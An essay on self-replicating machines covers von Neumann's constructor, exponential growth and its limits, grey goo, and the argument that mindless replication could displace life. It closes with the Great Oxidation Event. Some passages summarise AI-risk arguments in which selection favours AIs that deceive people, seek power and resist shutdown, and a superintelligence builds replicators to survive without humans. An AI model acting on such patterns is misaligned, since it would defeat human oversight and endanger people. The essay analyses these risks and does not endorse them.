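# Self-replicating machines that could displace life without human-level intelligence, and the oxygen-consuming nanobot scenario

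## What a self-replicating machine is and how its numbers grow

A self-replicating machine is an artificial device that builds working copies of itself from materials around it. Some writers on technological risk argue that such machines could displace living things by taking or spoiling the resources that life needs. They argue that the machines would only have to keep copying themselves, which would not require consciousness, emotion or human-level intelligence. Whether a particular machine could displace life depends on what it consumes, where its energy comes from, how fast it multiplies and what limits its growth.

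"Replicator" is a broader term than "self-replicating machine". It covers anything that makes copies of itself from materials around it, whether a cell, a machine or a program. Biologists often use the word more loosely. Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist who introduced it, defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) discusses this definition and its critics. By this definition a gene is a replicator, even though DNA needs a cell's machinery to copy it. The narrower sense is more useful for the question of displacement, because it is the whole cell or machine that uses up food and space.

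A replicator's closure is how much of that apparatus it can supply without outside help. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a book-length survey, divides closure into matter, energy and information. A system has matter closure if it can handle materials in every way its own construction requires, energy closure if it can get enough energy in the right forms, and information closure if it can direct the whole process. A shortfall in any of these makes the replicator depend on a supplier, who can stop it by withholding the missing item. Engineers use the word "vitamin" for the parts, typically microchips, that a mostly self-copying factory would still have to import, by analogy with people, who can reproduce but cannot make their own vitamin C. A fully closed replicator still takes in matter and energy, but it gets them from close by and processes them itself.

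### Von Neumann's constructor

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another as complicated as itself. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), published after his death from his lectures and an unfinished manuscript, gives a plausible reason to think it couldn't. A machine that builds another has to hold a full plan of its product, plus rules for carrying out the plan, so each generation ought to be simpler than the one before, just as the parts a machine tool makes are simpler than the tool. Self-copying seems even harder, because a machine that contained a complete plan of itself would need a plan of that plan, and so on without end. The plan also seemed too big to fit inside the machine. In a version of von Neumann's model laid out on a grid of squares, it took up more than twice as many squares as the machine it described.

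His solution uses three devices and a stored description. He pictured the devices in a large container, among an unlimited stock of simple parts such as girders, switches, muscles, and tools that weld and cut. The constructor, A, takes a coded description of any object and builds that object from the parts. The description is a chain of rigid links, on which a side-link stands for a one and a missing side-link for a zero. The copier, B, duplicates such a chain. The controller, C, switches on A and B in the right order and releases the finished product. The stored description is a chain that describes all three devices.

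A cycle begins when C starts B, which duplicates the description. C then starts A, which reads one copy and assembles a new A, B and C. Finally, C attaches a remaining copy to the new machine and cuts it loose, and the new machine can begin its own cycle. In the 1949 lectures, A destroys the description as it reads, so if B makes only two copies, the last one goes to the offspring and the parent has none. Each parent could then produce only one offspring, and the population would not keep doubling. The book's editor pointed out that making three copies leaves both parent and offspring able to continue.

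The regress stops because the description covers A, B and C but not itself. It needs no instructions for making a description, because B copies the chain as a plain string of links, without decoding it. Only A uses the chain as instructions. A copier of fixed size can duplicate a chain of any length, and von Neumann identified this as the step that gets round the rule that a maker must exceed what it makes. He also denied that the argument was circular, because he had specified A, B and C to work for any object before choosing them as the object to build.

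A copier has to probe its original, and probing a working machine could set off its switches and alter it. B therefore copies the chain of links instead of the machine itself, because the chain stays still.

Living cells do something similar. Freitas and Merkle match the constructor to ribosomes, which build proteins; the copier to the enzyme DNA polymerase; and the controller to the molecules that turn genes on and off. The description corresponds to DNA, which a cell both reads and copies. The match is loose, since cells contain much more than these parts.

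Von Neumann left out fuel and energy, which he meant to add later, and he supplied the parts ready-made. He showed that self-copying is logically possible, but not that a machine could dig up its own materials and find its own power, the tasks that make closure hard.

### Doubling

Suppose that a replicator copies itself in a time T and that every copy then does the same. The population doubles in each interval T, which is called the doubling time, and after a time t it has reached

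N = N0 × 2^(t/T)

where N0 is the number at the start. The speed comes from the copies joining in. Drexler (1986), in *Engines of Creation*, imagined a nanomachine, a machine about the size of a bacterium or smaller with parts measured in billionths of a metre, that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If the first machine did all the work, ten hours would yield 36 copies. If every copy works too, ten hours allows 36 doublings, and the total passes 68 billion.

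The formula holds for mass as well as number. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, studied grey goo, the scenario in which runaway nanomachines convert the living world into copies of themselves. He started with one nanomachine of about 70 million atoms, with a mass of 1.7 × 10^-18 kg, and ended with 1.2 × 10^15 kg, roughly the mass of carbon in all living things on his estimate. The second figure is about 7 × 10^32 times the first, and the number of doublings is

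log2(7 × 10^32) ≈ 109.

The time needed for 109 doublings depends only on the doubling time T. At 100 seconds each, they take about three hours, and at Drexler's 1,000 seconds, about thirty. A fast bacterium, which doubles every twenty minutes, would need a day and a half, and a factory that took a year to copy itself would need 109 years. Errors in the mass estimates change the number of doublings very little. If the carbon estimate is twice too high, the number falls by one, and a thousandfold error in the mass of the first machine changes it by only about ten. Most of the growth comes very late. Half of the final mass appears in the last doubling, and ten doublings before the end, the population is about a thousandth of its final size.

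Freitas's times are shorter than these. For a replication time of 100 seconds he gives 7,600 seconds, where the doubling formula gives 10,900, because he assumed that each component of an unfinished copy starts working as soon as it is ready. Growth then compounds continuously, and the mass multiplies by e, about 2.72, every 100 seconds instead of by 2. Seventy-six of these intervals increase the mass about as much as 109 doublings. He thought it usually more practical for a machine to finish its copy before putting it to work, in which case the doubling formula applies.

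### Why real growth falls short of the formula

Bacteria that can double in twenty minutes have existed for a very long time without turning the living world into bacteria, which would take a day and a half if they kept doubling at that rate. According to Freitas and Merkle, continuous exponential growth requires abundant material, energy and information, a place for wastes to go, room to place and move the copies, and freedom from heavy losses.

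Self-replicating machines can run out of room within a few generations. If six-sided machines on a flat surface each build copies against their own sides, the population stops doubling by the fifth generation, because machines in the middle are surrounded and only those at the edge have room to build. If the edge advances at a steady speed v, the patch covers an area of π(vt)² after time t, so doubling the time only quadruples the population, however fast each machine could work. Replicators that drift through the air are also limited by how fast they spread. On Freitas's figures, the descendants of a single release would need about a month to cover the Earth at a wind speed of 10 metres a second, although releases at many sites would cut that time sharply.

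Scarce materials slow copying roughly in proportion to the shortage of the scarcest ingredient. If an element makes up 4 per cent of a machine and 0.1 per cent of its feedstock, the machine has to process forty times its own weight in feedstock for every copy. A shortage of iron limits plankton in the open ocean in the same way.

Some possible food sources supply too little energy to run the machines. The natural radioactivity of ordinary rock yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, whereas the nanomachine designs that Freitas considered typically need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Sunlight supplies far more power, but it arrives at a limited rate, so machines that already cover the ground cannot collect more of it by multiplying.

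Waste heat also limits growth. Once a population has warmed its surroundings to the highest temperature at which it can still work, it can release only a fixed amount of heat per second. It can therefore add only a fixed mass per second, so growth becomes linear and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Freitas regarded this as a tighter limit on nanomachines that eat living matter than dispersal or materials.

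If each replicator produces copies at a rate b and dies at a rate m, the population grows at the rate b − m, and when m is larger than b it shrinks exponentially. A predator or a human defender can therefore reduce the population by removing replicators faster than they multiply, without catching them all at once. In practice, a doubling population soon outgrows a defence that removes a fixed number per hour, so the defence has to grow as well. Predators in nature do this by turning prey into more predators. In the simplest models, this is why the numbers of lynx and snowshoe hare in Canada rise and fall together in cycles.

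Ecologists often compress such limits into the logistic equation,

dN/dt = R × N × (1 − N/K)

where R is the growth rate without hindrance and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the surroundings can support. While N is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. At half the carrying capacity the growth rate per replicator has fallen by half, and at K growth stops.

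The doubling formula therefore gives roughly the minimum time. Growth must eventually level off at K, but whether that limits the damage depends on how large K is. The world outside is safe if K is a population that fits in a bottle, but if K amounts to most of the carbon in the biosphere, growth levels off only after the damage is done. In that case, slower growth helps mainly by giving people more time to notice and respond.

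### Copying, evolving and pursuing goals

A replicator need not evolve or want anything, although describing replicators as spreading and competing can easily suggest that they do.

Copying alone is common. A growing crystal repeats its own pattern, so by a naive definition it reproduces, but von Neumann remarked that nobody is willing to call this reproduction. He suggested reserving the word for things that can also pass on changes. He was interested in evolution, and Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* notes that he knew his scheme was not the simplest way to make a machine copy itself.

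Von Neumann's constructor can pass on changes because it builds its offspring from a stored description, the chain. The machine can also carry a device, D, that plays no part in copying but is described in the chain. According to von Neumann, a random change to the links that describe A, B or C, the parts that carry out replication, makes the next generation sterile. A change to the links that describe D gives the offspring an altered device, and later generations inherit it because B copies the altered chain. Damage to D itself is not inherited, because it doesn't change the description.

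Once inherited differences affect how fast machines multiply, natural selection begins, and it may change the machines in ways their designers did not intend. Designers could add a counter that halts copying after twenty generations, but selection would favour a mutant with a broken counter. Designers may be able to prevent such evolution. In a 2004 paper that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler held that manufacturing systems built with nanotechnology need no capacity for incremental mutation. But a replicator that never mutates still doubles, and the 109 doublings above already assume perfect copies.

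To pursue a goal, a system must adjust its behaviour according to whether some result is getting closer. RNA molecules that replicate in test tubes have evolved to behave in ways that promote their own copying, but Drexler calls it a kind of shorthand to speak of their purpose, since each molecule's behaviour is fixed for as long as it lasts. Some bacteria can adjust a little, swimming straight while conditions improve and tumbling off in a new direction when conditions worsen. Flatworms can learn which way to turn in a simple maze. A greater ability to adjust or learn does not mean faster copying. A bacterium with hardly any memory can double in twenty minutes, while people, who learn a great deal, take decades.

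The instructions for self-replication can also be short. Freitas and Merkle estimate that they often take under a million bits, less than a typical phone photo. How much control a replicator needs beyond that depends on where it works. Von Neumann thought it meaningless to call an automaton good or bad, fast or slow, without specifying its surroundings. In a bottle of prepared chemicals, a replicator can follow a fixed routine, but in a forest it would have to find food, break down hundreds of different substances and survive the weather.

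## The argument that replication is enough

The argument that machines could displace life simply by copying themselves has four premises:

1. Replicators can displace living things by growing faster than they do on resources that both need.
2. Fast growth requires neither consciousness nor emotion.
3. Machines could have better materials than living things and capture energy more effectively.
4. Nothing guarantees that the machines would stop while enough is left for life.

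The argument's conclusion is that machines could displace life even if they lacked consciousness, emotion and human-level intelligence. The premises do not establish this, because the second covers consciousness and emotion but not intelligence.

Consciousness means having experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain. Emotions are states such as fear, anger and affection. Human-level intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems across roughly the range that people can, while narrow competence is the ability to do one kind of task well in suitable conditions. A pocket calculator is narrowly competent at arithmetic but, as far as anyone can tell, has no consciousness, emotions or human-level intelligence. A dog probably feels fear and affection but cannot learn to design a bridge. A future machine might plan better than any person while experiencing nothing. So a machine that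 needs neither consciousness nor emotion to displace life might still need a great deal of intelligence.

### Growing faster on shared resources

A faster-growing population does not always drive a slower-growing one to extinction. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) distinguished two ways in which one kind of being can outcompete another. The winners can take the losers' resources until the losers die out, or the losers can survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of total wealth keeps shrinking. The second outcome would not displace anything already living, but Bostrom thought that it could also be a disaster, because the winners would use up matter and sunlight that might have supported better lives.

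A small difference in replication speed is enough to change the ratio of machines to organisms. Suppose that, without deaths, machines would double every ten days and organisms every eleven, and that deaths remove the same fraction of both. The ratio then doubles every 110 days, because 1/10 − 1/11 = 1/110. If there were one machine for every million organisms at the start, machines would match organisms in number after about six years.

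For the organisms to die out, the machines must also leave them too little to live on. A plant that needs 5 per cent of full sunlight to replace its losses will survive machines that let 10 per cent through, however fast they spread, but not machines that let through only 1 per cent. The outcome depends on which side can keep going when the resource is scarce, and that may not be the side that multiplies fastest when it is plentiful.

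Replicators can also harm living things that they do not compete with, by damaging the environment. *The Kingdom of Machines*, a commentary on the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, cites Peter Ward's hypothesis that bacteria have almost destroyed life more than once by mindlessly changing the air and the oceans. The first premise therefore describes only one route to displacement, and it holds only under certain conditions.

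### Competence without consciousness

The idea that machines might supplant people without sharing their feelings is older than electronic computers. Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. It argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for them what intellect had done for humanity. The machines would be free of jealousy, ambition and guilt, but Butler still gave them something like thought, imagining their minds as perpetually calm.

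He developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose people have destroyed their machines after reading a treatise against them. In *The Book of the Machines*, the chapter that opens the treatise, its fictional author describes a plant that closes its petals on a fly but ignores a drop of rain, and a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots towards the window. He asks what use consciousness is if the plant acts without it.

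He mainly argues that machines might one day become conscious, since people descend from things that were not conscious. His examples also support the second premise, because plants and bacteria feed, grow and crowd out their neighbours, probably without feeling anything.

The plant's narrow competence is enough to handle the few things that usually land on its flowers. In *The Machines*, the treatise's last chapter, the author writes that an oyster is adapted for as many emergencies as are likely to happen to it, and no more. He admits that machines cope badly when something disturbs their normal action, but replies that they are still in their infancy and keep improving. He thereby concedes that machines in a changeable world would need to be more versatile than they were.

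Other writers have imagined machines that are unconscious but highly intelligent. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, describes an example in George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). Eliot's narrator foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They take over unskilled work, then skilled work, until people die out. The machines do things as complicated as human language without awareness, and the narrator's discussion with a friend is partly about whether consciousness is an "idle parasite".

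Bostrom suggested how competition might remove consciousness. He imagined that people learn to copy their minds into computers, and that engineers then separate the copies into modules for arithmetic, language or planning. A copied mind that bought its arithmetic from a specialist firm would work more efficiently than one that did its own, so minds that kept all their abilities would gradually lose out. Eventually even personal decisions might pass to outside modules, until no conscious beings were left to benefit from the economy, which could keep growing.

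Bostrom described this outcome to weaken the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good. He did not predict it, and he allowed that the most efficient groupings of abilities might resemble human minds. He also set aside cases in which evolution makes things simpler, and some of his unconscious competitors are far more intelligent than people. His scenario, like Eliot's, shows how life might lose to something that feels nothing, but it gives no reason to think that the winner could be simple.

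### Machines that reproduce through people

No machine of Butler's time could copy itself. In *The Machines*, the middle chapter, the treatise answers the objection that machines have no reproductive system. It notes that red clover cannot reproduce without the humble bee, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people could be part of the machines' system in the same way. A machine does not have to make its own kind either. The treatise compares a steam engine to "a city or society", in which specialised machines make each part and others combine the parts.

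This is a good answer to the claim that machines do not reproduce. Mines, factories and workers can together provide the closure that no single engine can. But people are then a component of the replicator, which would stop working if it destroyed them, just as clover would die out if it starved its bees. Butler had accepted this in 1863, when he wrote that the end of humanity would leave the machines at least as badly off as people would be without animals. He expected the machines to treat people much as people treat horses and dogs, at least until the machines could reproduce by themselves.

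The treatise argues that people would find it hard to stop such machines by refusing to help them, because people also depend on machines. If people lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make more, it claims, they would die out in six weeks. It compares a sudden end to steam power to doubling the population without adding any food. Competition makes refusal harder still, because anyone who stops improving machines falls behind those who continue. People therefore do the competing that machines cannot do among themselves.

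Another writer in the novel replies that machines are extra limbs, not a rival species. In his account, a spade lengthens the arm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people may own at once. Butler had taken this view in an 1865 newspaper letter, and he later presented the attack on machines as an example of misused analogy. If machines are limbs, they spread because people want them, and they have no interests of their own. But competition can push people to adopt machines they would collectively prefer to do without.

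Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, applies similar reasoning to artificial intelligence in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He bases his argument on three features of natural selection: variation, the retention of traits from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. In his illustrative story, companies adapt AIs to many tasks under different restrictions. One company forbids its AI to break the law, while another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has more options, so it generally does better, and rivals copy it. Companies also drop human checks to save time and money. After many rounds, the most widespread AIs are those that deceive people, gain power and resist shutdown. A generation of AIs might last only minutes, so selection could act much faster than in biology.

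Hendrycks calls these traits selfish, though the word need not imply any feeling. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses it for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, an AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less well understood AIs is behaving selfishly, whatever its motives.

*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares this kind of selection with Spiegelman's monsters, RNA strands that evolved in a test tube to copy themselves faster by losing whatever they did not need for copying. AIs that did not have to respect human life and property might outcompete those that protected people, and then recycle human settlements into raw materials.

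These arguments depend on what competition rewards. Breeders have selected dogs for obedience, and customers may likewise prefer obedient AIs. Hendrycks replies that careful developers are not enough, because others will build less restricted systems and overtake them. Whether that happens depends on how reliably courts, regulators and customers punish the harm those systems cause. Hendrycks does not treat the outcome as fixed, and proposes regulation, constraints on AIs and institutions that encourage cooperation.

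His AIs also succeed by manipulating their overseers and making themselves essential to power grids and financial systems, which a simple replicator could not do. So his argument depends on the AIs being very intelligent, though not on their having malice or emotion.

### Small machines in *The Invincible*

Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) comes much closer to the claim that replication is enough. A spaceship's crew lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to a sister ship. One character, Dr Lauda, supposes that aliens landed there millions of years earlier and died, while their machines survived. The machines then competed with the planet's native life and with one another. The winners were tiny "flies" that gather in swarms and generate powerful electromagnetic fields. Their attacks reduce crew members to a state of infancy.

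The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles, in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life* (2020), traces this outcome to the machines having evolved to run on sunlight. Smaller machines need less of it, so selection made them smaller. Each fly has very little cognitive power, but the swarm can behave in complicated ways. Hayles compares this with computer simulations of fish and birds, in which each animal responds only to its four or five nearest neighbors and the rules take up a few lines of code.

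Lem's idea has some geometric support. The light a machine collects depends on its surface area, while its weight depends on its volume. A machine with half the length, width and height therefore collects twice as much light for its weight. This advantage disappears once machines cover the ground.

Capturing energy well is only one part of reproducing. A solar cell can convert more of the sunlight that falls on it than a leaf does, but a plant grows its own leaves from air, water and soil, while solar cells have to be made in a factory. The steam engines in Butler's treatise also depend on people. Its author finds it alarming that they consume their own fuel, when a plough has to draw its power from the food of a man or a horse, yet he also describes the army of miners, merchants and sailors who brought the engines their coal.

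Better materials raise the same difficulty. Many proposed nanomachines would be made of diamondoid, a stiff, diamond-like carbon material. Stiffness would give them an advantage over soft cells only if they could make diamondoid parts outside a laboratory. The third premise requires an advantage over the whole cycle of finding materials, capturing energy and building a copy. A machine with that advantage could still be very dull, and Drexler remarked that a replicator able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than crabgrass.

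Lem did not explain how his machines complete this cycle. Hayles observes that he simply supposed they could manufacture themselves, with modifications dictated by evolution. The novel makes it plausible that simple rules could coordinate an existing swarm, but coordination is a different task from mining, refining and making parts. The ancestors of Lem's flies came from a civilisation that had already mastered those manufacturing tasks.

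### Whether anything would stop them

The fourth premise, that nothing is certain to stop the machines, is weaker than it sounds because it could be true even if something almost always stopped them. They may run out of energy or materials, designers can build in limits, and people can fight back. The premise requires only that all of these could fail together, whether or not that is likely.

Bostrom discussed encrypting a replicator's control system as a possible safeguard, so that any random change would almost certainly destroy the machine. Mutation could then hardly ever remove a limit on copying. But encryption would also preserve the design of a replicator that someone had built without limits. Bostrom similarly argued that, for minds copied into computers, preventing dangerous mutants achieves nothing if some of the original minds already want to multiply as much as possible.

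Bostrom therefore looked for ways to change which types do best, such as taxing the outsourcing of mental work and subsidising conscious ways of living. A country that did this alone would fall behind rivals that cared only about output. He concluded that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. A singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a moral code that ensured its own enforcement. A ban on dangerous replicators has a similar problem, because one group that ignores it can release a machine that spreads everywhere.

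Bostrom also argued that the less efficient side might survive if the competitors are intelligent, because intelligent agents can form alliances. Advanced agents might be able to commit themselves permanently, so some of the less efficient could end up safely on the winning side. By contrast, when two species of plant or animal compete for exactly the same resources, the less efficient one can be expected to die out. Nobody could form an alliance with a swarm of mindless machines. But the machines could not anticipate human plans or change their own, which is a serious handicap in a conflict.

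### The case that a replicator needs powerful AI

Some critics of the grey goo scenario conclude that self-replicating machines would threaten humanity's survival only if they were intelligent. To spread across varied terrain, a machine would have to find energy, move to new ground, identify the elements there, and extract and refine them. It would then have to make parts, assemble them and pass on its instructions. The problems would differ from place to place. A machine with metal parts could not make them from hydrogen, and if it switched to another material, it would have to redesign them. It would have to do all this while people were trying to destroy it.

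These critics accept that a simple replicator could cause a catastrophe, but they doubt that it could destroy a society defending even a fraction of its resources, especially if the defenders had replicators of their own.

The critics argue that evolving machines would threaten humanity's survival only once they had become intelligent, as our own ancestors did. For example, if a machine had instructions to move one kilometre west, make a copy and repeat, and an error changed the kilometre to a metre, its descendants would be a thousand times closer together, but people could still pick them up and scrap them. If machines did become intelligent, the problem would be how to control them, and solutions developed for AI in general would apply to them too.

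Supporters of the replication argument can answer that a replicator doesn't need to consume everything. Carbon dioxide and water are available over most of the planet, so a machine that lived on them could follow the same routine almost anywhere. Something like an airborne mould could deprive plants of carbon dioxide without mining or refining anything. This is a good answer to the point about varied terrain, but it leaves open whether anyone could build such a machine and whether it would survive a determined attack.

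Viruses and pests suggest that a replicator might withstand human resistance without human-level intelligence. Viruses kill people, and pests have survived long campaigns to eradicate them. But no epidemic has wiped out humanity, and people can change their methods of defense, which a machine following a fixed routine cannot do.

Speed could take away that advantage. If a replicator doubles every hour, and the defenders release an equally fast counter-replicator from an equally small start one day later, the counter-replicator begins 24 doublings behind and is outnumbered by about 17 million to one. The defenders would have a much better chance if they had prepared or if the replicator were slower.

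Much of this disagreement is about whether the intelligence has to be in the machine or can be in its designer. A computer virus usually repeats a fixed trick, but its programmer may have thought hard about which security hole to use. A replicator could likewise follow simple rules that an intelligent designer chose to defeat the obvious countermeasures. The machine would need only narrow competence, but its success would still depend on the designer's intelligence.

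Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, sees replicators as tools for such an AI. He starts from the kind of dependence that Butler described. An AI whose computers rely on human workers would destroy itself by killing them, so it would first need its own means of manufacturing, which a pandemic could not provide. Algae could provide it, because they are solar-powered factories, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, that already copy themselves. An AI that could redesign algae, or build the airborne "diamondoid bacteria" that Yudkowsky has also proposed, might use either to make new computers and keep running after people had died.

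The replicators in this account may be as mindless as ordinary algae, since the AI does the planning. Supporters of the replication argument can point out that the machines would be just as dangerous if a person designed them or if they escaped by accident. Yudkowsky's side can reply that nobody has managed to design such machines, that a superintelligence might, and that it could time their release to give people no chance to respond.

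Others doubt that the AI would need new replicators, because it might keep itself going with existing robots, chips and power stations. Yudkowsky thinks a moderately intelligent system could not rebuild a collapsed economy with today's robots, but he expects that a superintelligence could. If he is right about superintelligence, it could do without people even if nobody builds a self-replicating nanomachine.

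## How photosynthetic microbes changed the atmosphere

About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the Earth's atmosphere, which had contained almost none. Geologists call this the Great Oxidation Event. The oxygen came from cyanobacteria, single-celled organisms that live on sunlight, water and carbon dioxide and give off oxygen as waste. They are the clearest known case of mindless replicators changing a planet's atmosphere, and the oxygen was poisonous to much of the life around them.

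*The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* (Olejarz et al., 2021) lists the main kinds of evidence for the event, which come from old rocks. Before the event, river sands contained grains of uraninite, a uranium mineral that does not last long in contact with oxygen. Later sands lack it, and rust-red beds appear on land. A pattern in sulphur isotopes that forms only in air with almost no oxygen also disappears. Models of that pattern put the earlier oxygen level at about a hundred-thousandth of today's, or lower.

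### How cyanobacteria release oxygen

Photosynthesis uses light to turn carbon dioxide into sugar, and for this it needs a supply of electrons. The earliest photosynthetic microbes probably took them from hydrogen and later from dissolved iron, which were available only in some places. Cyanobacteria take them from water. Their cells contain photosystem II, a cluster of proteins and pigments that splits water molecules, and *Three enzymes governed the rise of O2 on Earth* describes oxygen as a by-product of this step. The overall reaction is

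CO2 + H2O → CH2O + O2

where CH2O stands for sugar and other organic matter. Each atom of carbon that goes into organic matter therefore leaves one molecule of oxygen behind.

Suppose that photosynthesis fixes 1.2 × 10^14 kg of carbon a year, a round figure for the present day. A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units and an oxygen molecule has a mass of 32, so the oxygen released each year is

1.2 × 10^14 × 32/12 = 3.2 × 10^14 kg.

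The air holds about 1.19 × 10^18 kg of oxygen. At this rate, photosynthesis would release that much in about 3,700 years.

Respiration and decay reverse photosynthesis, so the amount of oxygen in the air does not double every 3,700 years. Animals, plants and microbes combine organic matter with oxygen and release carbon dioxide and water. Kadoya, Catling and colleagues (2020), in *Mantle data imply a decline of oxidizable volcanic gases could have triggered the Great Oxidation*, put the usual delay between photosynthesis and the reverse reaction at about 50 years today. Oxygen stays in the air for longer only if some organic matter escapes decay, usually because sediment buries it. If one carbon atom in a thousand escaped, photosynthesis would take 3.7 million years to add as much oxygen as the air now holds, even if nothing else consumed any.

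### Why the oxygen took so long to accumulate

On the early Earth, many substances reacted with oxygen and so removed it from the air. Such substances, which include carbon and ferrous iron, are called reductants. Volcanoes gave off hydrogen, carbon monoxide and hydrogen sulphide, and microbes gave off methane. The oceans contained dissolved iron, which reacted with oxygen and settled on the sea floor, where it helped to form the layered rocks known as banded iron formations.

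Kadoya and colleagues express the balance as a ratio:

K = (oxygen supplied by burial) / (oxygen consumed by volcanic gases and other fast-acting reductants).

Burial here includes both organic matter and pyrite, an iron-sulphur mineral. When K is below 1, reductants use up oxygen as fast as burial supplies it, and the surplus hydrogen slowly escapes to space. When K rises above 1, oxygen accumulates until it reacts with rocks on land fast enough to restore the balance.

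K could have risen because burial increased or because the sinks shrank. Living things take up the lighter isotope of carbon more readily, so the isotopes in ancient limestone can be used to estimate what share of carbon was buried as organic matter. The average was about 15 per cent before 2.5 billion years ago and about 18 per cent in a long period after the event, a difference within the margin of error. Kadoya and colleagues therefore looked at the sinks. Ancient lavas suggest that the mantle, the layer of rock from which volcanic gases come, gradually became more oxidised, and a more oxidised mantle gives off less hydrogen and carbon monoxide. The team ran its model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. By 2.48 billion years ago, K was above 1 in at least 95 per cent of the runs. When the team held the state of the mantle fixed, the model produced no lasting change.

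More recent measurements in *The Mantle Fe3+/ΣFe Ratio Has Doubled Since the Early Archean* (2026) also show that the mantle became more oxidised between 3 and 2.3 billion years ago, by enough to trigger the Great Oxidation Event according to existing calculations. But limestone may be a less reliable guide to organic carbon burial than its average isotope values suggest. *Carbon cycle inverse modeling suggests large changes in fractional organic burial* (2021) finds that the same isotope record is consistent with changes in burial large enough to explain the rise of oxygen, though shrinking oxygen sinks may have contributed. Both explanations require burial to release oxygen faster than the sinks removed it, but they differ over whether burial or the sinks changed more.

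Geologists also disagree about how long cyanobacteria had been producing oxygen before the Great Oxidation Event. Some evidence suggests that photosynthesis was releasing oxygen 3.5 billion years ago, more than a billion years before the event. Trost, Gennis and colleagues (2025), in *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*, argue that cyanobacteria began producing oxygen only at the time of the event. Ingersoll (2025), in *The Great Oxidation Event (GOE)*, cites an earlier calculation that gives some support to a late start, because photosynthesis at modern rates would have overwhelmed the Earth's reductants in about 100,000 years. But Ingersoll notes that the early rates may have been much lower.

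A shortage of nutrients could have kept oxygen levels low. In *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*, Horne, Goldblatt and Kump (2025) used a computer model of the Earth's carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus to try different starting dates for photosynthesis and for nitrogen fixation, the process by which microbes turn nitrogen gas into a form that cells can use. In runs without nitrogen fixation, the atmosphere stayed without oxygen until fungi colonised the land 750 million years ago. In the other runs, phosphorus limited the microbes' growth, because most of it reaches the sea only through the weathering of rocks on land. Starting photosynthesis earlier lengthened the delay before oxygen accumulated, because the microbes began growing before much phosphorus had built up at the surface. This result depends on the early oceans having been poor in phosphorus,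 which some geochemists dispute.

Slow copying can't explain a delay this long. A cell with a mass of 10^-15 kg that doubled once a day would become 10^12 kg of cells in only 90 days if nothing limited its growth. Cyanobacteria could have filled the sunlit ocean many times over while the air stayed almost free of oxygen. The supply of nutrients and reductants, along with the rate of burial, kept oxygen low.

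Once oxygen passed a threshold, it probably rose much faster. When the air contains very little oxygen, ultraviolet light splits water vapour into fragments that help methane and oxygen react, which removes both. A little more oxygen allows an ozone layer to form. The ozone blocks the ultraviolet light, so oxygen lasts longer in the air and more ozone forms. Ingersoll cites models in which the jump takes between a hundred and a hundred thousand years. The rocks cannot confirm this, because they show only that the jump took less than about 30 million years.

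Dodd, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event*, use the name "Great Oxidation Event" for a much longer interval, from about 2,430 to 2,060 million years ago, when oxygen rose to somewhere between 1 and 40 per cent of today's level and then fell. They measured phosphorus in fourteen rock formations on four continents. In the five regions where they could make the comparison, rocks from the high-oxygen phase contained on average between 1.6 and 9.2 times as much phosphorus as older or younger rocks. The measurements are scattered, but they fit the idea that extra nutrients increased photosynthesis and the burial of organic matter.

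Trost and colleagues doubt that oxygen ever rose so high. They calculate that it would have stopped rising at 2 per cent of the air, about a tenth of today's level, because oxygen disables nitrogenase, the enzyme cyanobacteria use to fix nitrogen. If they are right, the oxygen that cyanobacteria produced limited their own growth.

### What the oxygen did to other life

Oxygen is dangerous to cells that have no protection against it. It accepts electrons one at a time, which creates highly reactive molecules that damage DNA, proteins and fats. Before the Great Oxidation Event, most organisms were probably anaerobes, which live without oxygen, and the gas would have been toxic to many of them.

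*The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* (2022) describes the extinction that followed as among the most disastrous biological events in the planet's history. In Discover's *Earth's First Stable Dose of Oxygen Nearly Ended All Life*, the biogeochemist Simon Poulton said it was arguably "the biggest poisoning event of Earth's history".

The fossil record can't confirm this, because microbes rarely leave remains that can be used to count species. In *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, Algeo and Shen (2023) call the evidence for a mass extinction scant, though they think it reasonable to infer that a great many microbes died. The best evidence for a huge die-off comes from the end of the episode, when oxygen fell again. Stanford University's *Ancient die-off greater than the dinosaur extinction* describes Canadian rocks from which researchers inferred an enormous loss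 of microbial life then.

Some of the harm may have come from cold. Methane is a strong greenhouse gas, and oxygen destroys it. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025) links the loss of methane and similar gases to ice ages around the same time, some of which brought ice close to the Equator. The cold would have affected even organisms that could tolerate oxygen.

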